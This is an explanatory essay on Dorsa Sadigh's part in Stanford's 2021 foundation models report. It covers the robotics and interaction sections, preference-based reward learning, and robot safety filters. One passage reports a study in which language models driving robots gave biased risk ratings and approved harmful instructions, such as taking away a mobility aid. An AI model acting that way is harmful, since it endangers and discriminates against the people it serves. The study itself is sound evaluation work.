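# Dorsa Sadigh's contribution to Stanford's "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models"

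## The 2021 report and Sadigh's part in it

In August 2021 more than 100 people at Stanford University published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a book-length report in which they proposed the name "foundation model" for a kind of AI system. A developer trains one large model on broad data, and other people then adapt it to many tasks. Bommasani and colleagues tried to cover the whole subject, including what such models could do, how they worked, where people might use them and what harm they might cause.

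Dorsa Sadigh, a Stanford roboticist, is one of the report's authors. She is named on the sections about robotics and about how people interact with AI, which together fill about ten of the 160 pages before the references. How much of those pages can be credited to her depends a good deal on how the group wrote them.

### How the group wrote it

The project began in March 2021 as an informal community of Stanford students, faculty and researchers. Some worked on AI, while others wanted to use it in medicine or law, or had concerns about ethics and economics. They found large gaps in their understanding of one another's subjects, including basics such as how the technology worked and how companies were developing it. The existing literature covered only pieces of this, so they set out to write an overview. The community also led to Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models.

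Percy Liang, a computer scientist, started the report and set its framing. He and Rishi Bommasani then led what Bommasani and colleagues describe as a decentralized writing effort, and Drew Hudson drew the figures. The report has 26 sections in four parts: six sections on capabilities, three on applications (healthcare, law and education), eleven on technology and six on society. Robotics and interaction are among the capabilities sections, along with language, vision, reasoning and a philosophical section on whether a model can understand anything. Much of the report surveys existing work; the robotics section, for example, contains no new experiments.

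"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" also argued that universities should help to shape the technology, because a university has computer scientists, lawyers, economists and ethicists in one institution and doesn't need to profit from the result. Companies had built nearly all the existing foundation models. OpenAI had let a limited pool of people use its text generator GPT-3 but had not released the model, and few academic researchers could afford to train anything of that size. Bommasani and colleagues suggested public investment in computing for research. The proposal may well be right, but a university research group would be expected to favor it.

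### What counts as a foundation model

Bommasani and colleagues define a foundation model as one trained on broad data at scale that people can adapt to a wide range of later tasks. Their examples are BERT, a language model from Google, GPT-3, and CLIP, an OpenAI model that relates images to text. They chose the word "foundation", which critics soon disputed, because such a model is unfinished but much else is built on it.

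Most of these models depend on self-supervised learning, in which the training task comes from the data itself, so nobody has to label it. BERT's developers hid words in sentences and trained the model to guess them. Given "I like ___ sprouts", the model guesses the missing word, and the original sentence supplies the answer. Earlier systems often learned from hand-labelled examples, and the cost of labelling limited how much data developers could use.

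The model is first trained to fill gaps in sentences because what it learns about language this way helps with other tasks, such as answering questions. This first stage is called pretraining. Fitting the model to one of those tasks is called adaptation. A company might train the model further on its own internal documents, which researchers call fine-tuning. Or a user might leave the model alone and change only the input. For example, adding "TL;DR" to an article can get a better summary out of a language model.

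Emergence and homogenization are also central to the report's argument. Emergence means that a system's behaviour arises from training without anyone explicitly building it in. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. It could take on a new task from a description in plain language, which its developers had neither specifically trained it to do nor anticipated. Homogenization is the reuse of a few models or methods across many applications. By 2021 almost all of the leading language systems were adaptations of a handful of models such as BERT, so an improvement or a bias in one of those models could spread across the whole field.

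Bommasani and colleagues trace both tendencies over about thirty years:

| Stage | What emerges from training | What many applications share |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, from the 1990s | How to perform the task | The learning algorithm |
| Deep learning, from about 2010 | The features used for prediction | The model architecture |
| Foundation models, from the end of 2018 | Whole abilities, such as learning from a prompt | The model itself |

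"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" raises a concern about the bottom row, where the two tendencies combine. Many products depend on one model, and nobody fully knows what that model can do or where it will fail. The report calls aggressive homogenization under those conditions "risky business".

Language research had foundation models by 2021, but robotics did not. In its robotics section, "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" describes foundation models for robots as something still to be built. Much of what Sadigh co-wrote is therefore a forecast, along with advice on how to do the work.

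The definition varies somewhat between the report's sections and its web page. On the web page, Bommasani and colleagues add that training generally uses self-supervision at scale. The philosophy section says that no precise technical definition exists, then treats self-supervision as the one trait all foundation models share. The law section requires a self-supervised model that adapts quickly with little labelled data. These differences hardly matter for language models, but they could matter for robots. A model trained on varied recordings of people steering a robot by remote control fits the broad definition. However, the operator's commands are arguably a kind of label, so the model fits the philosophy section's version less well. The word "generally" on the web page leaves room for such a model.

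### Sadigh's work before and after 2021

Sadigh studies robots that learn from people and have to act around them. In an interview with the magazine Computer Vision News (2021) that September, a month after the report came out, Sadigh, then an assistant professor, said she worked in human-robot interaction and aimed to develop algorithms for robots that can work with people safely and reliably. Her laboratory, the Stanford Intelligent and Interactive Autonomous Systems Group (ILIAD), was also interested at the time in how new norms and conventions emerge between agents that interact repeatedly over a long period.

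Several of her earlier papers are about cars that take people into account. The publications in her official Stanford University profile, *Dorsa Sadigh*, include a 2018 paper on planning for cars that coordinate with people. According to its subtitle, the planner considers how the car's movements affect what people do and has the car actively gather information about a person's internal state. Another 2018 paper is about cars that influence people to make more use of a road's capacity, and a 2019 paper is about checking the robustness of autonomous cars that take humans into account.

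Sadigh earned her bachelor's degree in 2012 and her doctorate in 2017, both in electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley, according to *Dorsa Sadigh*, a short biography from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. Her awards include a Sloan Fellowship and a CAREER award from the US National Science Foundation. The institute describes her interests as the intersection of robot learning and human-robot interaction. The two sections she signed match these interests less closely than their titles suggest, because the interaction section is mostly about software, with examples such as writing assistants, image generators and code-completion tools.

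Stanford now lists her as an associate professor of computer science and of electrical engineering, and as a senior fellow at the institute. She is on partial leave from June 1, 2025 to May 31, 2027.

### Who signed the two sections

Section 2.3, on robotics, lists nine authors. Siddharth Karamcheti comes first, and Jeannette Bohg, Sadigh and Chelsea Finn come last, in that order. Between them are Annie Chen, Suvir Mirchandani, Suraj Nair, Krishnan Srinivasan and Kyle Hsu. Section 2.5, on interaction, has six authors: Joon Sung Park, Chris Donahue, Mina Lee, Karamcheti, Sadigh and Michael S. Bernstein.

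Karamcheti and Sadigh are the only two people on both lists. He was a doctoral student in her laboratory from 2019 to 2025, according to the group's membership page, Stanford ILIAD's *People*. His other adviser was Percy Liang, who had started the report. The same page shows that Bohg and Finn have each supervised students jointly with Sadigh, and that Mirchandani is now one of her doctoral students. Andy Shih, who was in her group from 2019 to 2024, signed the section on reasoning and search. Her laboratory may therefore have contributed to more of the report than her name alone suggests. It is equally possible that Karamcheti contributed more than she did to the pages under her name.

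The order of the names is weak evidence of who did what. Neither list is alphabetical. In computer science, the first author is commonly whoever did most of the work, and the last are senior people who supervised it. The robotics list seems to follow this convention, with a student first and three doctoral supervisors last. If the convention holds here, Karamcheti probably led the drafting and Sadigh advised, but the authors don't explain the order. Two names in the byline of the section on adaptation have asterisks, which usually mark equal contribution, but neither of Sadigh's sections has them. Attribution is easiest for the section on training, where Alex Tamkin is the only listed author.

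Even a byline with a single name doesn't establish who contributed to a section. Bommasani and colleagues explain that a subset of the authors wrote each section, but discussions ran across sections, so the contributions "generally came from a broader set" of people. They also caution that not every author holds every view in the report.

The first warning means that nobody can attribute a particular sentence in either section to Sadigh. The second means that her name on the report's title page is no evidence of what she thinks about, say, copyright or the environment. It even weakens the usual presumption that people agree with what they sign, though I would give that little weight for a section by nine authors on their own subject. It would be odd for a roboticist to sign six pages on robotics if she rejected their main argument. It is therefore accurate to attribute the robotics section's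 arguments to Sadigh and eight colleagues, but not to Sadigh alone.

### Her research in the citations

The clearest trace of Sadigh in the references is a 2018 paper by Erdem Bıyık and Sadigh. Bıyık was a doctoral student in her laboratory from 2017 to 2022. The robotics section cites the paper in a passage on how a person can tell a robot what to do. The person might show the robot the finished state, describe the task in words, play a video of somebody doing it, correct the robot as it goes along, or physically push it. The paper is cited for another method, comparisons, in which the person says which of two or more robot behaviours they prefer.

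The same list cites two of Karamcheti's papers, one from 2017 for instructions in natural language and one from 2020 for corrections during a task. He wrote the first before he joined Sadigh's group and the second while he was in it. The interaction section also cites a paper he led in 2021. These citations are evidence of the laboratory's presence in the text, but only indirect evidence of Sadigh's.

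One citation in a long list is weak evidence that Sadigh shaped the section, and Finn has at least as good a claim to it. Finn's papers with other researchers support the passages on predicting what a robot's actions will cause and on inferring a person's goals from behaviour. "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" does treat telling a robot what one wants as a necessary first step, before the robot learns how to do anything. This counts somewhat in Sadigh's favour, because her comparison work addresses that problem. Her name is therefore unsurprising there, but that does not show that she contributed the idea.

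### The 2022 revision

Bommasani and colleagues revised the report in July 2022, but there is no sign that they changed the substance of the sections Sadigh signed. Their summaries of the robotics and interaction sections on the web page match those in the revised text almost word for word, though there may be small edits further down. The revised interaction section does cite a 2022 paper on collaborative writing with AI. The robotics section cites nothing later than 2021, so its forecasts belong to that year even in the revised version.

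## The report's case for foundation models built for robots

Sadigh and her eight co-authors want what they call "generalist" robots, which can cook a new meal in a kitchen they have never seen. Their section is mainly about robots that move around a home and handle objects, though they expect most of the argument to apply to factories, building sites and cars.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* claims that existing foundation models "will not suffice" for robots. GPT-3 learned from a fixed collection of text that its predictions couldn't change, but a robot's actions change what it perceives next. If it knocks the orange juice carton while reaching for it, the next camera image shows the carton in a new position, and the robot has to carry on from there. Engineers call this a closed loop. Researchers in language and vision had mostly worked with fixed datasets, so their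 success didn't show that the same approach would work for robots.

The contrast is somewhat overstated, because each word GPT-3 writes also becomes part of its input for the next one. The lack of data may be the better argument, since ordinary web text doesn't record the motor commands needed to lift a carton.

The nine authors therefore propose robotic foundation models, which developers would train to help robots understand or carry out many tasks in many settings. These models would still use large-scale self-supervised learning, but on different data. The authors don't settle on one design. Most language problems can be recast as text in and text out, whereas robot problems have many kinds of input and output. They distinguish task specification, which is finding out what a person wants, from task learning, which is working out how to do it.

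### What "make breakfast" means

One person who tells a robot to "make breakfast" expects fried eggs, toast and orange juice, while another expects idlis (steamed rice cakes) with sambar (a lentil stew) and filter coffee. The instruction doesn't specify which meal the person wants or what they would hate the robot to do along the way. Ideally, the robot could also apply its understanding of the task to similar ones, so that if it can fetch orange juice, it can also fetch milk.

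The nine authors define task specification as turning a person's description of a task into a number that measures the robot's progress, usually with a reward function. A reward function for making toast might give a high score to browned bread on a plate, a lower one to bread still in the toaster, and a negative one to a burnt slice. The robot can use the score to choose between actions, notice that it has failed, or decide to ask for help.

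People find different descriptions natural at different times, so the authors want a model that accepts all the kinds of input mentioned earlier, including a photograph of the finished table and a push that moves the robot's arm away from the stove. Sadigh had worked on several of these. Stanford ILIAD's *Publications* lists her papers on comparisons from 2017 onwards and one on physical corrections from May 2021. The survey *Toward General-Purpose Robots via Foundation Models* (2023) describes later robots that took even more kinds of input, including hand-drawn images.

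One possible design takes an instruction and the robot's current camera image and returns a reward. A model trained on enough varied language and images might also give sensible rewards for instructions and kitchens it had not seen. The report calls producing rewards that generalize this way an open problem, and says only that robotic foundation models are "arguably" well suited to it. *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* (2022), by other researchers, soon took up part of this problem by testing whether existing models could specify robot tasks without further training.

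### Learning a reward from comparisons

Pairwise comparison, in which a person watches two attempts by a robot and picks one, is the input closest to Sadigh's own research. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) argue that this is easier for people than scoring a robot's behaviour or demonstrating the task. People can't score behaviour reliably. Even experts struggle to steer an arm with many joints, and what people demonstrate tends to differ from what they want a robot to do.

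Each attempt is a trajectory, a sequence of the robot's states and actions. Researchers choose features, such as speed, and score each trajectory on them. The reward R is a weighted sum of these scores, and the weights represent what the person cares about. The robot doesn't know the weights, so it has to infer them from the person's choices.

People are inconsistent, especially when two options are about equally good. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore assume that the chance of choosing trajectory A over trajectory B depends on the difference in reward:

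P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, write the same model as exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))). If the rewards are equal, the person picks A half the time. If they differ by 1, the person picks the option with the higher reward 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95% of the time.

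Suppose the robot has to carry a glass of orange juice to the table. It can go slowly, which scores 1 for speed and 3 for steadiness, or quickly, which scores 3 for speed and 1 for steadiness. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the user is one of two types, and that the robot starts out thinking each is equally likely. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Type of user | Weight on speed | Weight on steadiness | Reward, slow trip | Reward, quick trip | Chance of choosing slow |
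|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 73% |
| Hurried | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 27% |

The user picks the slow trip. By Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies its prior belief in each type of user by the chance that this type would pick the slow trip, then rescales so that the beliefs add up to 1. The probability that the user is careful becomes (0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27), or 73%. Averaged over the two types, the estimated weight on speed falls from 0.55 to 0.43 and the weight on steadiness rises from 0.55 to 0.67. The robot had rated both trips at 2.2, and it now rates the slow one at about 2.4 and the quick one at about 2.0.

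One answer is limited evidence. A second choice of the same kind would raise the probability that the user is careful to 88%, while the opposite choice would return it to 50%.

The actual method uses a continuous range of weights instead of two types, and approximates the probability distribution over them with 1,000 sampled sets of weights. Bıyık and Sadigh limit the weight vector to a length of at most 1, because doubling every weight would leave the ranking of trajectories unchanged. The length still affects the choice model, since larger weights imply larger reward differences and so more consistent answers.

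The robot also has to decide what to ask. Bıyık and Sadigh's algorithm looks for questions that will rule out many possible weights whichever answer the person gives. In their driving simulator, working out the best question took 79 seconds each time, while the person waited. Choosing ten questions at once cut this to about 5 seconds per question but lost some efficiency, because the algorithm had to choose the later questions in a batch without the answers to the earlier ones. Bıyık and colleagues later changed the rule for choosing questions after finding cases where it failed, but kept the choice model.

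Ten people tried the method on two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing a ball, and answered 150 questions. About 70 answers were enough to produce sensible driving, and about 100 gave reasonable results for the ball. The system learned odd preferences as readily as ordinary ones. For example, one participant preferred a collision to leaving the road.

These results are real, but they are far from a robot that can make breakfast. Bıyık and Sadigh chose the features by hand, four for each task in the user study, and nobody could list in advance every feature that matters in a fried egg. A pretrained model might supply the features, and might need far fewer answers because it would already have learned what people usually like. That is a reasonable guess at how comparisons would fit into a robotic foundation model, but the nine authors only list comparisons as an input and don't explain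 how a model would use them.

### Learning how to cook it

Once breakfast is specified as eggs and toast, the robot needs a policy, a function that turns its observations and its goal into actions. The robot acts, observes the result and applies the policy again until it has finished.

The nine authors suggest that a foundation model for this might learn a joint distribution over actions, sensor observations, rewards and other relevant quantities. A joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of these. Anyone who has it can fix the quantities they know and ask about the rest, which statisticians call conditioning. Depending on what is fixed, the same model would address three different problems:

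- Dynamics modelling, p(future observations | actions, past observations), predicts what the robot will see if it does something. Given an image of an egg in the gripper and a command to squeeze hard, the model should predict a broken egg.
- Policy learning, p(actions | observations, goal), gives the actions. The goal is a fried egg and the egg is on the counter, so the robot should probably pick it up.
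- Inverse reinforcement learning, p(reward function | observations, actions), works backwards from behaviour to its purpose. If somebody keeps turning down the heat under the eggs, they probably like them soft.

The comparison method is a close relative of inverse reinforcement learning, except that it infers the reward function from a person's answers.

A developer could train such a model autoregressively, by having it predict each item in a recording from the items before it. GPT-3 learned to predict words this way. For a robot, the sequence might be a camera image, a motor command, and the next image. By the chain rule of probability, multiplying the probabilities for each step gives the joint distribution. For three items, p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂). A model that predicts every step well has therefore learned the probability of the whole sequence.

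Getting dynamics, policies and reward functions from one model is harder than it sounds. A model trained in time order directly predicts what comes next, which suits dynamics and policies. Inferring a reward function from a finished breakfast would require either training sequences that put the reward last or heavy computation over many possible reward functions. Policies have a problem too, because the learned distribution describes what the people or robots in the recordings tended to do. If most of them burned the toast, a faithful model would also burn it, unless the goal or the reward steered it towards the better examples. The nine authors don't discuss either difficulty.

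Their other suggestion is to train a model on how a robot's senses relate to each other. A robot records video, touch, sound and its own movements at once, and nobody has to label the data. A model could learn to predict one sensor's readings from another's, or to judge whether two recordings come from the same stretch of time. To do this well, it would have to learn, for example, that the force sensor in the wrist registers a jolt when the video shows a glass hitting the counter.

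Two of the nine, Srinivasan and Bohg, had already helped to build a system like this. In *Making Sense of Vision and Touch*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2018) trained a robot arm to push pegs into holes with about two millimetres to spare. They first trained a network on camera images, wrist forces and arm position. It learned to detect whether one stream had been shifted in time, and to predict how the image would move and whether the arm was about to touch something. The network compressed its inputs into 128 numbers. Lee and colleagues then froze it and used trial and error to train a small policy on those numbers, with only 3% of the model's parameters. In simulation, the arm needed both vision and touch to do the task well. The pretraining needed no hand labelling, but Lee and colleagues wrote the reward function for the peg task by hand.

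The larger hope is that pretrained robots could adapt to new situations. A robot pretrained on many kitchens might already have learned that stoves usually stand against walls and produce heat only when turned on. It could then learn a new kitchen from a little experience. From many cooking videos and a few demonstrations, it might learn to fry an egg the way a particular person likes it. The same knowledge might transfer to a robot with a different body. The nine authors cite no experiments for these kitchen examples. They argue mostly by analogy with language and vision, where pretrained models had adapted to new tasks from little data.

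### Where the data would come from

The nine authors call data "the key stumbling block". Developers of language models could collect text from the web, but roboticists had no comparable collection of robot data and hadn't agreed on which kinds would help most. The authors consider four sources of data.

**Robot interaction.** Recordings of robots at work contain the motor commands that other sources lack. People can steer the robot remotely or guide its arm by hand, or the robot can experiment by itself. One dataset the section cites is *RoboNet* (Dasari, Ebert and colleagues, 2019), which contains about 162,000 recorded trajectories from seven kinds of robot, most of them making random movements among objects. Dasari, Ebert and colleagues pretrained a model on data from all but one kind of arm, then trained it further on around 400 trajectories from that arm. It did better than a model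 trained only on the new arm with 4 to 20 times as much data.

This is probably the section's best evidence that pretraining can help a robot, but it covers only pushing and placing objects. The model also needed the extra 400 trajectories to control an entirely new arm. The nine authors acknowledge that nobody knew how to collect robot data on the scale of web text, and that even data on that scale might not be enough because of the closed loop. They point out that robots can generate their own data, although a robot practising in a real kitchen may break things.

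The web has many videos of people cooking in all sorts of kitchens, but they don't record motor commands, and a human hand looks and moves differently from a gripper. Three of the section's authors, Chen, Nair and Finn, had found a way to use such videos only for the reward. In *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos* (2021), they trained a network to judge whether two videos show the same task. A person then plays the robot a video of, say, somebody closing a door. The robot predicts what it would see after various sequences of actions, scores each prediction by its similarity to the video, and carries out the sequence with the best score.

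Chen and colleagues trained a real arm in front of a file cabinet and tested it in front of a toy kitchen. With human videos of six tasks, the arm closed the kitchen door in 13 of 20 attempts and pushed a tissue box in the direction it hadn't practised in 14 of 20. Without human videos, it succeeded at most 5 and 8 times. More variety didn't reliably help, since videos of twelve tasks led to only 10 and 9 successes. With 20 attempts each, some of these differences will be due to chance. The method also needed robot demonstrations and labelled videos, and they tried it only on coarse movements. Of all these experiments, closing the toy door came closest to the report's kitchen.

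**Language.** Text contains a lot of general knowledge about breakfast, and instructions are easy to give, but it is hard to connect words to what a robot sees and does. In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, Lynch and Sermanet (2020) recorded people steering a simulated robot around a tabletop with no set task. They showed short clips to other people and asked what instruction would get the robot from the first frame to the last. Less than 1% of the data needed such an instruction. From the rest, the policy learned to reach the final image of a clip, and it could apply those skills when given an instruction in words.

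Adding a pretrained language model let the robot follow thousands of reworded instructions, in 16 languages, without new demonstrations. This is a good example of a foundation model making another system more flexible, but the model mainly helped the robot handle synonyms. The robot's physical skills still came from the recordings, and it worked on one simulated table with a fixed set of objects.

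**Simulation.** A simulated robot can practise indefinitely without damaging anything. But simulated physics is never quite right, and a simulated kitchen may lack the clutter of a real one. A common remedy is to vary the simulation at random, for example its friction or lighting, so that the real world looks like one more variation. The section cites OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), in which a policy trained entirely in simulation controlled a real hand. In ten trials on the hardest kind of scramble, it succeeded twice and got at least halfway in six. Those trials used a cube with built-in sensors. When the system had to read the faces by camera, it never completed the scramble.

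The gap is clearer in an easier task from the same paper, in which the hand had to turn a block to as many as 50 requested positions in a row. A policy trained with manually chosen variations averaged 42.5 successes in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand. When the variations widened automatically during much longer training, the averages were 46.7 and 32. The report says that skills learned this way transfer "with some success", which is about right.

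They suspect that a robotic foundation model may need all four sources, but they cite no experiment that supports this. The closest results each combine two sources. Chen and colleagues used human video with robot recordings, and Lynch and Sermanet used a language model with simulated robot recordings. In 2021, before Sadigh and others built general robot models such as Octo and OpenVLA, no one knew whether the benefits would combine in a single model.

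## The risks the report saw for robots and for the people who use AI

A robot has to act to produce data, and it can do damage while it acts. Sadigh and her eight co-authors call this a "chicken-and-egg problem" because engineers have to set a robot's safety limits before it collects data, but some dangers only show up once it has started.

The nine authors warn that strict safety requirements may make a robot worse at its task or cause it to fail in new ways. Suppose engineers program a robot to avoid the stove and slow down near people before it practises in a new kitchen. On the first day, it stacks wet plates at the edge of the counter and they slide off. The engineers add a rule against using the edge. This leaves less room on the counter, so the robot starts putting pans on the floor, where somebody can trip over them.

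The report's most practical remedy is to make serious mistakes impossible. Engineers can remove everything breakable from the kitchen, or build a more sophisticated robot that physically can't do certain kinds of harm. Otherwise somebody has to replace what the robot breaks. The robot could also tidy up after each attempt, so that it can keep practising without a person there. But a robot that has only handled plastic cups has learned little about glass ones, and it can't put a cup back on the shelf if it has broken it.

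The authors list several lines of research on robots that behave unexpectedly in new situations. One is causal analysis, in which researchers change one feature of a situation at a time to find out what the robot's behaviour depends on. This works only for features that researchers think to change. The authors also want better tools for evaluating safety, realistic simulation, formal guarantees, and safety limits that a human operator can understand.

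Simulation has since become a useful way to measure how often robots act unsafely. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 vision-language-action models, which take images and instructions and output robot actions. It counted a simulated run as unsafe if, for example, the robot pressed on furniture with more than 200 newtons, moved an uninvolved object by more than 5 millimetres, or tilted what it was carrying by more than 15 degrees. Fifteen models had success rates above 90% on tabletop tasks, yet 18–28% of their runs were unsafe. In simulated kitchens, 38–56% of the successful runs broke at least one safety rule.

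Five millimetres is strict, and some of these violations wouldn't matter in a real home, but the simulations also contained no people whom a robot could have hurt. Either way, a high success rate is poor evidence that a robot is safe. In another set of tests, *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), weaker models failed more dangerously. Changes to the scene or the camera's view also reduced safety far more than ordinary changes in wording did, so a robot may be less safe in an unfamiliar kitchen.

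### What a formal guarantee involves

The nine authors name one guarantee, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method for computing the states from which a robot can still avoid failure. *Safety with Agency* (2025) defines the largest safe set as all the states from which some way of acting keeps the robot out of failure indefinitely. Outside that set, the robot will eventually fail, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

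An engineer first defines failure with a margin ℓ(s), which is negative when the robot has failed. The calculation then gives every state s a value:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }

Here f(s, a) is the state that follows if the robot takes action a. V is the smallest margin the robot will have if it acts as safely as it can from now on.

For example, a robot is pushing a tray towards the edge of a counter at 3 centimetres per step, and it can slow the tray by 1 centimetre per step each time. The margin is the distance to the edge. If the edge is 4 centimetres away, the tray moves 2 more centimetres, then 1, and stops with 1 to spare, so V = 1. If the edge is 2 centimetres away, the same braking takes the tray 1 centimetre past the edge, so V = −1 even while the tray is still on the counter, because the robot can no longer stop it in time.

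Engineers can use V in a safety filter, which checks each action before the robot carries it out and substitutes a safer one if V would fall too low. The classical method requires equations for how everything moves, and there are no good ones for an open bag of candy. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) instead used a world model, a network that predicts what a robot's actions will cause. The researchers trained it on 1,300 recordings of a robot arm near an open bag of Skittles. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, lifted the bag without spilling in 150, and spilled candy in the other 150. The researchers labelled the images that showed a spill, then approximated V using the model's predictions.

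To test the filter, they trained a policy to spill candy, using demonstrations in which a person sealed the bag's opening and then lifted the bag by the wrong end. With an open bag and no filter, this policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter it spilled in 4, and in three of those only one Skittle fell. The filter hardly affected a competent policy, and it also worked with Skittles bags of other colors. But it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&Ms bag, which were stiffer.

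This is an improvement but not a guarantee. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their system "currently lacks formal assurances", because the world model, the spill detector and the estimate of V can all be wrong. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, in which the filter becomes more cautious when the world model's recent predictions have been inaccurate.

The chicken-and-egg problem also remains. A filter of this kind can prevent only outcomes that the world model can predict, so the training data has to include some failures. Spilling candy 150 times to collect that data does little harm, but nobody would collect data on burns or falls by causing them repeatedly.

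A statistical guarantee has weaker requirements, but it also needs examples of failure. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) describes a filter that gives each action a danger score and blocks those at or above a cut-off. To let through at most 5% of unsafe actions, engineers who have recorded 99 such actions set the cut-off at the fifth-lowest of their scores. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 recorded unsafe actions. The limit holds only on average, and only if the dangers the robot meets come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, which may well not be the case in a new kitchen.

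The guarantee also doesn't limit how many safe actions the filter blocks. If a safe push and a dangerous one look the same in the filter's input, the filter has to block both. Mootz and colleagues measure this by sorting recorded actions into groups of similar situations. Suppose 30 of 100 safe actions fall into groups that also contain a dangerous one. They prove that a filter that makes one decision per group must block at least those 30 to stop every recorded dangerous action. A trained filter can make finer distinctions, but it still faces the trade-off the nine authors feared, where making a robot very safe can leave it of little use.

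Another approach is to detect failures as they develop. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a Stanford thesis co-supervised by Sadigh's co-author Jeannette Bohg, presents monitors that check for inconsistent behaviour and lack of progress. They need no examples of failure, which avoids part of the chicken-and-egg problem. However, *When World Models Lie* points out that detecting danger doesn't tell us how the robot should respond.

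### Easier to build, harder to check

In the interaction section's main claim, the six authors expected foundation models to lower a tool's "threshold", which is how hard it is to get started, and raise its "ceiling", which is how much people can do with it. Both terms come from interface design.

Before foundation models, developers who wanted to try out an AI feature often had to collect data and train a model without knowing whether anyone would like the result. With a language model, they could describe the feature in words and test it quickly. The authors also imagined more ambitious uses, such as a fan supplying a theme and getting a song in the style of a favorite band, or a business owner describing a product and getting a website. Both uses were forecasts in 2021 and are now common.

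They also hoped that the line between developers and users would blur, so that people could shape models to their own values. The critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis objected to the section's claims, but its main example is fairly modest. In it, an online community wants to filter its own discussions. A standard filter fits badly, because a forum for adult material tolerates posts that others would remove, while a science forum may not want personal anecdotes. The members agree on a description of what to remove. Software puts this description into a language model's prompt with each new comment, and perhaps a few examples, and the model labels the comment. This requires no training, and the members can change the rule by editing the description.

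The authors acknowledge that the same power could silence some members. This risk largely depends on whether the community has really agreed. A majority, or a single moderator, can write a description that removes a minority's posts, and the model will apply it to every comment.

Their other warnings are more general:

- Foundation models can be less predictable than models built for one purpose. Researchers had trouble getting GPT-3 to do the intended task consistently, and people without training in machine learning may find it even harder to work out what a model can do.
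- A model may draw on biased associations without the community noticing. The authors say that monitoring for this will be a large burden on the groups that use these models.
- If a model writes somebody's emails, the recipients may not know whom to trust, and it is unclear who the author is or who owns the text.
- Models learn from records of what people did, which don't necessarily show what caused what. A filter based on old moderation decisions might learn that posts in a certain dialect tended to disappear, and go on removing them.

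The first two warnings weaken the hope of a low threshold, because someone who can now build a filter without expertise still needs expertise to find out whether it is fair. The report mentions both facts and recommends more research on reliability, along with familiar design principles such as involving everyone affected and leaving users in control. It doesn't explain how a volunteer moderator would check whether a filter is fair.

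### Hidden bias in robots

Bias in a robot's language model can be hard to spot. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), Azeem, Hundt and colleagues wrote prompts for 16 robot tasks, such as judging whether to trust a co-worker or whom to rescue first. They described people in the prompts by gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability or age, and measured the probability that a model assigned to each possible answer. In one task, a security robot had to rate a person's risk as low, medium or high.

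Mistral 7B, a small open model, gave "high" a probability of at least 70% for Palestinian, Muslim and Middle-Eastern people. GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers a probability near zero in most cases, but a very high probability in the exceptions. It rated "mute" people as untrustworthy. It also predicted with at least 80% probability that a "gypsy" person's room would be dirty, but made no such prediction for a Romani person, although both words refer to the same group. A community that checked only a few cases, or only the word "Romani", could easily have concluded that the model was fair.

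Azeem and colleagues also gave models dangerous, violent and unlawful instructions in ordinary language. Every model they tested failed, for example by approving a request to take away a person's mobility aid.

No robot acted on any of these answers. The bias tests also put the personal characteristic directly into the prompt, which a careful developer would avoid. Both models in those tests are now badly out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to robots in late 2026. The way GPT-3.5 failed still matters, especially because of homogenization. If many robots use the same language model, they may all share a prejudice that appears rarely but with high confidence.

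### Whether users can steer a robot

In the interaction section, the authors warn that robotic tools and sensors designed for one group may fail people with different abilities unless the devices can adapt quickly. They also hope that models that adjust to each user could help balance a person's direct control of a robot against automation. They offer no experiments on either point.

The candy filter illustrates the second issue. Nakamura and colleagues also used it while a person steered the arm. The filter overrode the operator's movement when they pulled the bag up sharply by the closed end, slowed a side-to-side motion, and did not change a safe grasp. Few people would object to being overruled when handling a bag of Skittles, but someone who relies on a robot arm to eat might, particularly if the designers had tested the filter only on people who move differently from them.

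One answer is to let users state the safety rules. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a reachability filter that takes a rule in words, such as an instruction to avoid the milk box. They ran it on 50 simulated scenes per task, with a robot that ignored the rule without the filter. The results below are for the version that used camera images.

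| Task | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, with filter | Success, no filter | Success, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block past obstacles | 76% | 46% | 100% | 40% |
| Wiping up dirt (success = share of dirt removed) | 84% | 72% | 62% | 6% |

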